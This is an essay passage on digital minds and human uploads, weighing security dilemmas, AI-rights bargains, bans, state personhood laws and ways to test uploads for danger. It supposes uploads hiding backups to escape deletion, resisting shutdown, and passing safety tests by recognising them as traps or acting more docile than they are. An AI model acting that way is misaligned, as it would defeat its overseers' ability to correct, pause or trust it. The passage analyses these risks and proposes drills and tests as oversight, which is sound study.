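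He gives three reasons a sceptic might disagree. Artificial minds may be impossible or undetectable, humans may have some value that nothing else can replace, or people may owe very little to future generations. The doubt about detection is serious because if people stepped aside for successors that turned out to have no experiences, they would have given up all future human happiness for nothing.

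His argument is also weaker for uploads than for the creatures he has in mind. Uploads needn't age or fall ill, but a faithful upload would inherit the cruelty, prejudice and unfulfillable desires that he hopes to leave behind. Someone would have to edit those out, which nobody knows how to do.

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise removes much of the remaining motive for human extinction. If 0.01 per cent of a vast economy could keep billions of humans in comfort, their extinction would free at most that share for their successors. Shiller himself accepts that a few human communities could stay for the sake of diversity, and in a large enough economy these could include everyone who wanted to live that way.

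Shiller regards attachment to one's own species as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. People who want grandchildren may feel that this attachment is more like love for one's family, which most moral views allow within limits. They could accept that digital minds have equal moral status without thinking that humans have a duty to die out.

Humans who freely chose to die out would keep their self-determination, but a digital majority that agreed with Shiller could make that choice for them. It could gradually bring about human extinction without violence by taxing farmland and ending funding for schools and maternity wards.

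## What follows from treating digital minds as threats

Someone can believe that digital minds are dangerous and still oppose every measure proposed against them. By the rule given earlier, a precaution is worth taking if it lowers the chance of a loss by enough to justify its burden. Even if the loss would be enormous, a particular precaution may not make it less likely, and some would make it more likely. Suppose Helen's ministry worries that she may one day resist shutdown, so it announces that it will delete her at the first sign of disobedience. She had no plans to resist, but the announcement gives her a reason to.

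A precaution can also harm minds that pose no threat. If lawmakers banned all uploads because they feared superorganisms, they would punish Helen for what a million copies of someone else might do.

### Precautions that look like attacks

In what political scientists call the security dilemma, two sides that only want to be safe can frighten each other into a war. Suppose the ministry installs a switch that erases every copy of Helen, intending to use it only in an emergency. Helen can't be sure of that intention, so she hides a backup on a foreign server. She only wants to survive, but the ministry takes the backup as a sign that she is preparing to revolt. Both can see that if the ministry is ever going to use the switch, it should do so before she hides more backups.

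In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and neither side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both conditions could hold for digital minds. A first strike might erase a mind or black out a city within seconds, and a hidden backup is equally useful to a mind that wants to escape and one that wants to rebel.

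The danger is greater if uploads are growing more powerful. The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the rising power of Athens. If humans expect uploads to become much stronger, they have a reason to act against them while they still can, and the uploads have a reason to expect this.

### A game with two players

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models this kind of conflict as a game between humans and AI systems. The systems can plan, have somewhat different goals from humans, and are strong enough that they might win a war but can't be sure of it. Each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. Humans can attack by shutting the systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. The model doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. The first number in each cell is the digital minds' payoff and the second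 is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave them alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital minds attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Digital minds leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, digital minds get a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. They do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but the result holds for any payoffs ranked in the same order.

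Humans would have a commercial motive to attack digital minds. Under present law, a developer owns its AI system. A system that pursues its own goals wastes the developer's computing power, so the developer will want to replace it. The developer would keep the savings from doing so, but everyone would share the risk that the system retaliates.

The table fits some digital minds better than others. Helen would lose a lot if an attack on humans harmed her husband and son. If that cut her payoff from attacking peaceful humans to below 3,000, she would stay peaceful as long as she expected humans to. A superorganism with no human relatives would be closer to the player in the table. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, which they suggest may be accurate if the systems are copies with identical goals.

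### Trade instead of a truce

An obvious remedy is to give digital minds a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans still make the systems work for them but have to treat them less badly. If the systems obey, their payoff is 1,500 and the humans' is 3,500. The systems prefer this to war, which would give them 1,000, and humans prefer it to leaving the systems alone, which would give them 3,000.

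This peace is fragile. It divides the 5,000 that a one-sided attack would have won. The systems need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to keep the bargain, so no division would work if the attack would have won only 3,999. The burden of the right also falls on humans, so the systems have reason to expect that humans will eventually withdraw it.

A treaty against attacking would be no better, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it.

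Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that support many small deals. Digital minds could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them, as corporations already can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either party could go to court if the other didn't deliver. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so the bottom right cell of the table becomes the best outcome for both.

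The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the impatience is slight. If each side values every deal 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth

3 / 0.001 = 3,000

and trade never catches up with the 5,000 from an attack. For it to do so, the discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per deal. Fast uploads might find this difficult. To an upload running at 100 times human speed, a week between deals would feel like almost two years. More valuable deals would solve the problem, but the model also keeps the reward for attacking at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, when in reality there would be more to steal.

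Trust matters too. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does best to attack. Let T be the value of continued trade and q the probability that the other side will keep the peace. Keeping the peace is the better choice when

q > 1,000 / (T − 4,000)

Each side has to be more than 50 per cent confident in the other if trade is worth 6,000, but 10 per cent is enough if it's worth 14,000. Giving AI rights could raise the value of trade by making trade possible. It might also raise confidence, because a government that lets AI own property has shown that it would rather trade than fight.

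Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and none of this research involved trading partners that could copy themselves, as digital minds could.

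### Making the other side stronger

Digital minds with money could buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could end an AI's need for peace. They would therefore deny digital minds any right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private, and might require them to report what they use computing power for. They also suggest that humans could build a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AI seized power. That would make an attack less rewarding, but it would also recreate the security dilemma by giving the AI a reason to disable the system first.

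They conclude that rights are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that conflict is practically certain without rights, which is a strange thing to expect of uploads like Helen. If the chance of conflict were only 5 per cent, rights that made digital minds much stronger could easily raise it.

Even if peace survives a shift in power, humans may lose most of their bargaining power and have to accept worse terms. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what remains. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives them more than that. If digital minds became powerful enough to have a 90 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 72 per cent from a war and humans 8 per cent, so humans would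 do better to accept 10 per cent than to fight.

Digital minds might also stop keeping their promises once they were strong enough. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes that AI should own its software and the computers it needs, answers that digital minds would want the contract for protection against one another. A court that let strong AIs rob humans might let them rob weaker AIs next. This answer is reasonable if there are many rival minds, but it doesn't help if one superorganism dominates the rest. Digital minds could also run courts that protected only digital minds, just as many human societies enforced contracts among free people while allowing slavery.

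*Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights* quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio as calling AI rights a "huge mistake", because humans would no longer be allowed to shut the systems down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already limits some people's rights in order to protect others, as when courts imprison people, so it could permit an off-switch as long as there was due process. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI can go offline temporarily without permanent harm.

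That is less true of uploads with families. If a court paused Helen for ten years, she would miss ten years of her son's life. The law would also have to allow a pause before the hearing, much as police can arrest someone before a trial. Otherwise, during a two-week hearing, an upload at Helen's speed would have nearly four years of its own time to hide backups.

### Banning digital minds

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He was mainly worried that such research could cause suffering on an enormous scale. The best argument for a ban is that a mind nobody makes can't suffer or take power, and nobody has to imprison or delete it.

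But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so regulators would struggle to decide which projects to stop. Hanson would add that a ban in some countries just moves the work to others. Metzinger's moratorium wouldn't do much to protect human self-determination either, because developers could still build unconscious systems that did people's jobs or ran an army. A ban on every capable digital mind would protect it better, but would mean giving up far more medicine and wealth. People who expect uploading to save them from death would also lose their only hope.

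Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) defends a narrower rule, under which companies may build useful machines but not ones to which humans would have moral obligations. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on her later work to argue that products designed to seem vulnerable or intimate make conflict between humans more likely, since some people will want to protect them and others won't. Bryson's rule is attractive for built AI because developers can choose what to build. But a faithful upload of Maria the schoolteacher would be a copy of someone to whom people already had obligations, so the rule would probably ban uploads.

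### Slowing down emulation research

Some opponents of emulation research agree with Salamon that real uploads could make humans safer. They object to what researchers would discover along the way. Long before anyone could emulate a whole brain, researchers would understand some of the methods it uses to learn, and AI developers could copy those methods. Every stage of the research before a working emulation would therefore make AI more dangerous, and the research might never produce one.

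Defenders of brain mapping reply that a map of the whole brain may not reveal much more about how the brain learns, because neuroscientists have already studied small pieces of the cortex, its outer layer, in great detail. But they say the map could show how small, specialised circuits produce drives such as compassion, which might help developers build kinder AI. Opponents answer that people have often been wrong when they claimed their research would do more for safety than for AI's abilities.

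In 2026 the defenders have the better case for projects that only map the brain's wiring. AI has become very capable without copying the brain in any detail, so a wiring diagram seems unlikely to be what makes it dangerous. The opponents have a stronger case against projects that model how the brain learns. A delay would also have a downside, because computers would get cheaper in the meantime and increase the advantage of the first few people uploaded.

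### Minds that want to serve

If developers made only willing servants, there might be no conflict to manage. A willing servant would also be better off than a mind that wanted freedom and couldn't have it.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to this in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They argue that if an AI has the same moral status as a human, its designers should give it enough self-respect to recognise its worth and enough freedom to work out its own values. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales similarly argues that designing such minds to serve would violate their autonomy.

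Few people think a happy sheepdog has suffered an injustice, even though it enjoys herding because people bred it to. The comparison with digital minds is limited, because a digital mind with human intelligence could understand alternatives that a sheepdog can't, unless its designers made sure that it never took them seriously.

These objections matter only if the minds have moral status. Building an obedient, unconscious tool probably wrongs nobody. Uploads are the hardest case, because an engineer who wanted a servile upload would have to start with a person who wasn't servile or search for one of the rare people who are.

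Servile minds would also be only as safe as their owners. As with Caplan's docile workers, a would-be dictator would find them extremely useful.

### Accepting uploads and taxing them

Hanson preferred letting uploads live, work and trade among humans, and if necessary taxing them to compensate those made worse off. The best argument for this policy is that those who benefit would gain enough to fund the compensation.

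His example of the contract lawyers shows how it could work. Clients spent $100,000 an hour in total, first on 1,000 human lawyers and eventually on 50,000 uploads that cost $2 an hour each to run. With a tax of $1 an hour on each upload, copying would stop when pay fell to $3 an hour, so there would be about 33,000 uploads. The tax would raise about $33,000 an hour, or $33 for each of the original human lawyers, who could stop working. Clients would still get about 33 times as many hours of legal work as before.

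The tax wouldn't make the remaining uploads poorer, because they would earn $3 and keep $2. Its burden would fall on clients and on uploads who wanted more copies. A tax of $8 would leave room for only 10,000 uploads but raise $80,000 an hour, so a government might be tempted to keep raising it. Hanson thought that taxing uploads especially heavily or treating them as property would be unwise, because either might provoke a revolt.

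The main objection is practical. Uploads can do legal work from any country with a data centre, so they would tend to move to wherever the tax was lowest. Governments would have to identify who had lost out, which Hanson admitted they often fail to do. The former lawyers would also depend on the government for their income.

### If the minds are harmless

In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims ask what safety measures would mean for AI systems that can be harmed. Developers confine their systems, monitor them, deceive them in tests, change their goals and delete them. Doing these things to humans would raise serious ethical objections. They conclude that protecting humans from AI is in moderately strong tension with protecting AI from humans, and they want researchers to look for measures that protect both. Understanding a system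 better is one candidate, since it could reveal both dangerous plans and signs of distress.

Treating harmless people as dangerous has a long history. In 1942 the United States government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, into camps. In 1988 Congress apologised and blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Accusers have sometimes profited, and Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. A company that owned a million uploads would have a similar financial interest in calling them too dangerous to free.

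The comparison is weakest on power. Digital minds might be able to double their numbers every month, think a hundred times faster than their guards and survive in hidden backups, and Japanese Americans couldn't do any of these things. Someone can fear these abilities without believing anything false or insulting about digital minds. But having a dangerous ability doesn't show that a mind intends to use it. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat Helen as a criminal just because another upload became one.

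The comparison also fails for minds that don't exist yet, because refusing to create an upload doesn't put anybody in a camp. This reasoning doesn't apply to refusing to run an upload that already exists, or refusing to let it own anything.

Mistakes in the other direction could be worse for humans, since they might never regain control once they lost it to digital minds. That makes reversible precautions especially valuable. Deleting every copy of a suspected upload can't be undone, but someone who pauses it and keeps its file can later switch it back on and apologise. The upload will have lost time with its family but none of its own life. Leaving it running alone in a sealed computer could be crueller than pausing it, because at 100 times human speed a one-year investigation would feel like a century in solitary confinement.

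### Laws against AI personhood

Three American states, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, have enacted laws against AI personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and others were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

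None of these politicians seems to have had uploads in mind, but some of the wording might cover them. *Idaho Legislation* reproduces in full Idaho's 2022 statute, under which AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood". The statute doesn't define artificial intelligence. A lawyer for an upload could argue that a copied human mind isn't artificial intelligence, and that someone who was already a person doesn't need to be granted personhood. The state could reply that the upload is a new program running on an inanimate object. The argument that she was already a person works only if she is the same person as the original, so an Idaho judge might have to decide whether she is, which philosophers still dispute.

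Utah's 2024 law excludes a longer list of things from legal personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the list also includes land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases. SAN reports that the law stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. An upload would find a ban on recognising personhood harder to get around than a ban on granting it, but she could still argue that she isn't AI.

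That argument would probably fail in Ohio if the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* became law. The bill defines AI to include "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning, which describes an upload well. Her lawyer could argue that she really thinks rather than simulating thought, but the bill also declares every AI system nonsentient. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) explains that it would stop AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability.

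If Maria uploaded herself in Ohio under this bill, the upload couldn't own Maria's house or stay married to Maria's husband. Salib and Goldstein's plan wouldn't work there either, because a mind that can't own anything has little reason to trade. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told Fox News that he wants no doubt about AI's legal status "no matter how sophisticated" it becomes (*Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*).

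While these laws are in force, a judge might have to ignore overwhelming evidence that an upload is conscious. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently even as research on AI minds continues, but "permanently" is too strong, since legislatures can repeal them.

The laws would give humans some protection against losing control by consent. A state court couldn't easily give the vote to millions of digital minds when the law denies them personhood. The laws would do much less to stop humans from losing control through force or competition. Idaho's statute doesn't limit how many digital minds a company may own, how fast it may run them or what jobs it may give them.

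## What evidence would settle the question

No uploads exist to test, but people who disagree about them can still work out what observations would change their minds. Those observations depend on whether the fear is about uploads' agendas, their efficiency or their need for resources.

### Eight combinations

Each of these three fears may or may not be justified, which gives eight possible worlds. In the table, uploads have the same agendas as humans if they want what biological humans typically want, and different agendas if they want things most biological humans would oppose. Their productive efficiency is high if they do good work for less than a human can live on. Overlap is high if they use a large part of the energy, land and materials that humans depend on. The entries apply only if no special laws restrain uploads. "At risk" means that humans could plausibly lose control.

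| Agendas | Efficiency | Overlap | Is self-determination at risk? | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Low | Low | Hardly | Consent, if many idle uploads can vote |
| Same | Low | High | Slightly | Competition, if someone subsidises the uploads |
| Same | High | Low | Yes | Competition or consent |
| Same | High | High | Yes, and so are livelihoods | Competition or consent |
| Different | Low | Low | Slightly | Force, if someone gives them weapons |
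| Different | Low | High | Somewhat | Force, in a fight over resources |
| Different | High | Low | Yes | Force, competition or consent |
| Different | High | High | More than in any other case | Force, competition or consent |

Humans are at serious risk in every row where efficiency is high. Uploads with ordinary human wishes, running on desert sunlight that nobody else wants, could still take over essential work until a human strike no longer mattered. High efficiency therefore comes closest to being enough on its own to end human control. It isn't quite enough, because humans who lost their jobs could stay in charge if they still owned most of the economy and controlled the courts and the army.

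None of the three is strictly necessary for digital minds to threaten human self-determination. Suppose a country lets its pensioners upload themselves when they retire. The uploads do no work, cost little to keep and want what pensioners usually want, but they never die. After a century or two they might outnumber the biological voters. A single expensive upload could also seize power if someone gave it control of the country's missiles.

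Uploads whose agendas differ from ours would do little harm without the power to act on them. A few such uploads that are very expensive to run would be about as dangerous as a few billionaires with unusual agendas. If uploads are also efficient, different agendas make the use of force more likely and remove some of the reasons to leave humans alone. Needing the same resources as humans mainly worsens the other dangers. Uploads that can't earn much can't outbid a farmer for a field, but if they have already taken the farmer's customers, competition for resources makes food and heating more expensive as well.

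Testing uploads' characters is therefore unlikely to settle the question. Even perfect evidence that uploads were kind would leave humans at risk in the third and fourth rows, or from a dictator with obedient uploads.

### What to measure

Some observations would be much more likely if uploads were a threat than if they weren't, and others much less likely.

| | Would raise the estimate of threat | Would lower it |
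|---|---|---|
| Agendas | After 50 years of their own time, uploads differ from their originals far more than the originals vary from week to week | Uploads and their copies stay within that ordinary variation |
| Efficiency | An hour of equally good work costs less than a human's food and rent, and the human share of income falls | Uploads remain dearer than human workers for years, even as computers get cheaper |
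| Resources | Uploads need little power each but multiply quickly, and food, heating and rent take more of poor people's income | These stay affordable while the number of uploads grows a hundredfold |
| Control | Humans order something that uploads oppose and can't get it done | Humans get it done, on a matter the uploads care about |

To test Helen's agenda, researchers would have to start before the scan. Suppose they ask her 200 questions a week for ten weeks and also give her real decisions, such as whether to grant a friend's appeal. She contradicts the previous week's answers 15 per cent of the time. The researchers can then calculate

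drift ratio = upload's disagreement with Helen / Helen's disagreement with herself

If the upload disagrees with her on 17 per cent of questions, the ratio is about 1.1 and the copying has changed very little. If it disagrees on 40 per cent, the ratio is about 2.7, and either the emulation is faulty or the upload has already changed.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, defends this kind of benchmark for AI imitations of people. He argues that a good copy should respond to each kind of situation with about the same range of behaviour as the original. Comparing the copy with what the original did six months later is a mistake, in his view, because the original wouldn't have done exactly the same thing twice. He compares a person's character to a climate. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year but can say how often it rains in spring.

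The interval between tests matters. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that people's answers to repeated surveys differ partly because they have changed their minds. If Helen had two years between tests instead of a week, she would contradict herself more often, and a bad copy of her would look better by comparison.

If the scan destroys Helen's brain, researchers can compare the upload only with records of her. They also have nobody to compare it with once it has lived through a century of its own time. An average score can mislead too, because an upload that kept Helen's taste in music, food and jokes would score well on most questionnaires even if it stopped believing that elected ministers should make the big decisions. Researchers would have to decide in advance which answers matter most.

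They should then repeat the tests on copies. For example, they could tell a hundred copies of Helen that the budget will pay for only fifty, and see whether the copies accept the ministry's choice of which fifty to fund or help one another hide.

Whether digital minds work more efficiently than humans is easier to measure, since employers keep accounts. The comparison has to use work of equal quality and include the cost of checking it. The human share of income is a poor early warning because it will stay at 100 per cent until a digital mind owns something. Labour's share would fall sooner, but it can also fall just because more income is going to human shareholders. A better sign might be how much essential work humans could still stop by striking.

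One working emulation would do more to settle the question of resources than more argument would. Estimates of the computing power an upload needs differ by a factor of ten billion, and the first emulation would at least show an amount that is enough. Rising food prices would be harder to interpret because drought and war also raise them, so researchers would have to compare places where uploads were multiplying with similar places where they weren't.

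Human control should be tested more directly, with drills. Once a year, a legislature could order a tenth of all uploads to pause for a day, or make human staff run the tax office without digital help. If the uploads delayed the order until it no longer mattered, or if the staff no longer knew how to collect taxes, humans would know that they had less control than they thought. A successful drill would be weaker evidence, because uploads might obey a small order to avoid alarming anyone. Drills could also distress uploads, since one that expects to be paused may reasonably wonder whether it will wake up.

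### Language models that imitate people

The closest thing to a fidelity test today uses a language model to predict what someone would say next from what they have already said, without access to their brain.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then answered questions as each of them, and the participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart. In the best-known result, cited in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the models reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own.

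That sounds close to a copy, but many of the questions are easy to guess. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, and most of the results below come from Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

| Who or what answered | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Model given age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
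| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given the same information and trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model with the interview and survey answers scores 92 per cent, calculated in the same way as the 85 per cent. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent without using any information about the individual. The model closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and a person's agreement with themselves.

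The participants also played five games for real money, including one where they decided how much to share with someone else. The interviews didn't help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with the most information had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for assuming that everybody made the average choice. The participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. What people say about themselves seems to predict what they will say next much better than what they will do with money. A test of an upload's agenda would therefore have to include how it behaves when something is at stake.

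Toubia and colleagues collected a public dataset for building such models. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions, then repeated some of the questions in a fourth. People's answers in the fourth session were about 82 per cent consistent with their earlier ones. Models built from the data scored 72 per cent on questions they had not been given.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave this method a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, with 19 new studies of 1,784 of the same people on subjects such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. Models given a person's earlier answers had an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Models given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, and models given no information about the person averaged 0.734. The correlation between people's answers and those of their models averaged about 0.20, where 0 means no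 relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Two models can be equally accurate but differ in how well their predictions correlate with people's answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate how little control they feel they have, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. If a model predicts 3 for both, each prediction is off by one point and the two people look the same. If it predicts 3 and 5, each prediction is still off by one point, but the ranking is correct. Researchers testing uploads should report both accuracy and correlation, because an upload could resemble its original more than it resembled anyone else and still have drifted a long way.

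The models also made systematic errors. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also expressed more trust in people, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, than their human counterparts' answers did. A consistent error like this in emulation software would be more dangerous than random mistakes, because it would push a million different uploads the same way, while random mistakes would partly cancel out.

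Specialised training improves predictions of individuals' behaviour but doesn't make them good. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a model called Chiron on 288,307 records, some of them synthetic. Chiron predicted individuals' behaviour with an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent across 29 areas, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 per cent for leading general-purpose models.

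People who know someone well may notice things that questionnaires miss. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from the past ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the imitations' replies and the volunteer's own. The strangers preferred one imitation's replies to the volunteer's, but the friends ranked the volunteer's replies first more often than any imitation's. If a government let strangers certify uploads, it could approve many that the originals' friends would reject.

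In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), 20 friends and colleagues of one author chatted with the author and with a program imitating the author. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, they had to choose between the program and a friend pretending to be the author, and they chose the program seven times.

Neither result is reliably different from chance. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 43 to 82 per cent, so the study doesn't show that the author's friends couldn't tell the difference. The rules also made it harder for them to tell. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent questions like what they had given the author for a birthday. A faithful upload could answer that question, so a test of uploads should allow it.

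None of these experiments followed an imitation for long enough to measure value drift. Brunet knows of no study in which people talked to an imitation for weeks or months to see when they would notice it wasn't the real person, and he proposes tests of up to six months. *CloneMem* (2026) used invented life records to test whether AI imitations could follow changes in a person's opinions and experiences. The imitations often fell back on generic stories and had trouble distinguishing real commitments from things a person was just trying out.

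Keeping an imitation constant is easier than making it accurate. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) points out that methods for stabilising an assigned personality can preserve an inaccurate one just as well. Likewise, if an upload's owner restarted it every month from a saved state, its values would hardly change, even if the scan had got them wrong.

These studies are useful for designing tests, but they provide very little evidence about how uploads would behave. A low score may only mean that the model had too little information about the person, which wouldn't be a problem for a faithful copy of the brain. A high score doesn't show that the model shares the person's reasons.

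### How far a passed test should change an estimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ministry thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Helen's upload is dangerous, meaning that it would help to overrule humans if it got the opportunity. The ministry tests the upload by making the national payments system look unguarded. An upload passes if it reports the fault. The ministry believes that 95 per cent of harmless uploads would pass, but only 30 per cent of dangerous ones.

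Out of 100 uploads like this, 80 would be harmless and 76 of those would pass. Twenty would be dangerous and six of those would pass. If Helen's upload passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20 per cent to

6 / (6 + 76) = 7 per cent

Suppose that 20 of 100 uploads are dangerous, and that most of the dangerous ones would suspect the test was a trap, so that 90 per cent of them would pass. Then 18 dangerous uploads would pass along with 76 harmless ones, and a pass would lower the estimated chance that an upload is dangerous only from 20 to 19 per cent. The value of a pass depends on how much less often dangerous uploads pass than harmless ones, which is hard to know without dangerous uploads to test.

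The ministry would learn more from a failed test. With the original numbers, 14 dangerous uploads and four harmless ones would fail, so a failure would raise the estimated probability that an upload is dangerous to 78 per cent. Even then, roughly one in five of the uploads the ministry condemned would be harmless.

If the ministry restarts Helen from the same saved state and stages the same scene, she will probably do the same thing again, so a hundredth pass adds almost no evidence. Different tests would add more, but if one dangerous upload in ten could recognise every test as a test, two dangerous uploads among the original 100 would always pass. No number of tests could then bring the estimate below 2 in 82, or about 2.4 per cent.

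### Why good results may not last

An upload would know what a test was, and if the original person had read about staged temptations, the upload would remember reading about them. It would also know that failing could mean deletion, so even a harmless upload would have a reason to act more docile than it is.

Asking uploads about themselves won't get around this. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that language models would understate their tendencies when describing themselves, and it held in all eight evaluations. The models may not know how they behave, so this needn't be deception, and people are often wrong about themselves too. But the result is a good reason to trust behavior over self-description.

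Testers can't copy a human, but they could start two copies of an upload such as Helen from the same moment, put them in the same scene, and give only one a hint that it was a test. If the copies behaved differently, the testers would know that she was acting for an audience. But this method involves deceiving her.

Brunet proposes a related experiment on AI imitations. Some would believe that an operator could reset them, and others that their mistakes were permanent. In each group, the operator would secretly undo the consequences of mistakes for only half. He expects caution to depend on what the imitation believes. If he is right and uploads are similar, a careful person's upload might become reckless after learning that it has a backup, and tests of the original person wouldn't predict that.

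Small trials also say little about large populations. If *n* unrelated uploads all turn out to be harmless, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the true proportion of dangerous ones is below roughly

3 / n

If 300 uploads pass a perfect test, up to 1 per cent of all uploads could still be dangerous, which would be 100,000 in a population of ten million. Testing 300 copies of one person would tell us much less, because it would be more like testing that person 300 times. Testing individuals also cannot show what ten million uploads would do to wages or elections.

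A company could edit an upload after it passed testing. Shulman argues that under fierce competition, alterations that raised output could spread even if they increased the risk of insanity or changed the upload's values, because firms that refused them would go out of business. A regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the tested file and allow companies to run only copies that matched it. This would work for copies that are reset each morning, but not for an upload that keeps its memories from day to day, because its file changes every time it forms a memory.

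If uploads were fast and copied themselves often, the results could also be out of date before anyone published them.

### Evidence that comes too late

The clearest evidence that humans have lost control would be a failed attempt to take it back, but that evidence would come too late to act on. Feygin and colleagues describe a small version of this problem. A person might regret being uploaded and find that nobody could turn the upload off because ethics rules protected it. A society could find itself in the same position with millions of uploads.

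Feygin and colleagues also think it very likely that a mind that never dies would turn malicious at some point. They give no evidence for this, and many people grow gentler with age. But no test of limited length could rule out such a change.

Legislators could instead decide early which warning signs would make them stop. For example, a law could suspend new copying licences if labour's share of income fell below 40 per cent, or if uploads failed to carry out an order in two annual drills. It would be better to choose the limits before uploads existed, because businesses that later grew rich from uploads would argue that each limit was too strict, and some voters might be uploads themselves. Even good limits would fail if the numbers changed faster than a legislature could meet.

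### The burden of proof

If the evidence remains inconclusive, a lot depends on who has to prove their case. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is reasonably safe before they sell it, and the same rule could apply to the makers of uploads. The makers would know the most about their product and profit from it, while most of the people who stood to lose their self-determination would have had no say. A mistake might also be permanent.

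The best reply is that nobody could meet this burden of proof. No test can prove that an upload will never seize power, just as no parent can prove that a baby won't grow up to be a tyrant. Demanding proof would therefore amount to a ban and have the same drawbacks. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad had mixed opinions on a moratorium on conscious digital minds until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour.

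Instead of demanding certainty, a regulator could ask for a low enough probability of danger. Let B be what people lose if the regulator refuses a harmless upload, and L what they lose if it approves a dangerous one. Approval is worthwhile when the probability of danger is below

B / (B + L)

If L is nine times B, the limit is 10 per cent, and Helen's upload would qualify after the test that brought the estimate down to 7 per cent. If L is 99 times B, the limit is 1 per cent, and she would not qualify even after passing every test in the example. Two people who agree about all the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether to run her, because they judge the size of L relative to B differently.

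L differs between decisions about Helen. One slow copy on a sealed server could do little damage, and the ministry could pause it, whereas a million fast copies with control of the payments system could do damage that nobody could undo. The same evidence could justify running the one copy but not the million, so the makers should have to prove more before each step that would be hard to reverse.

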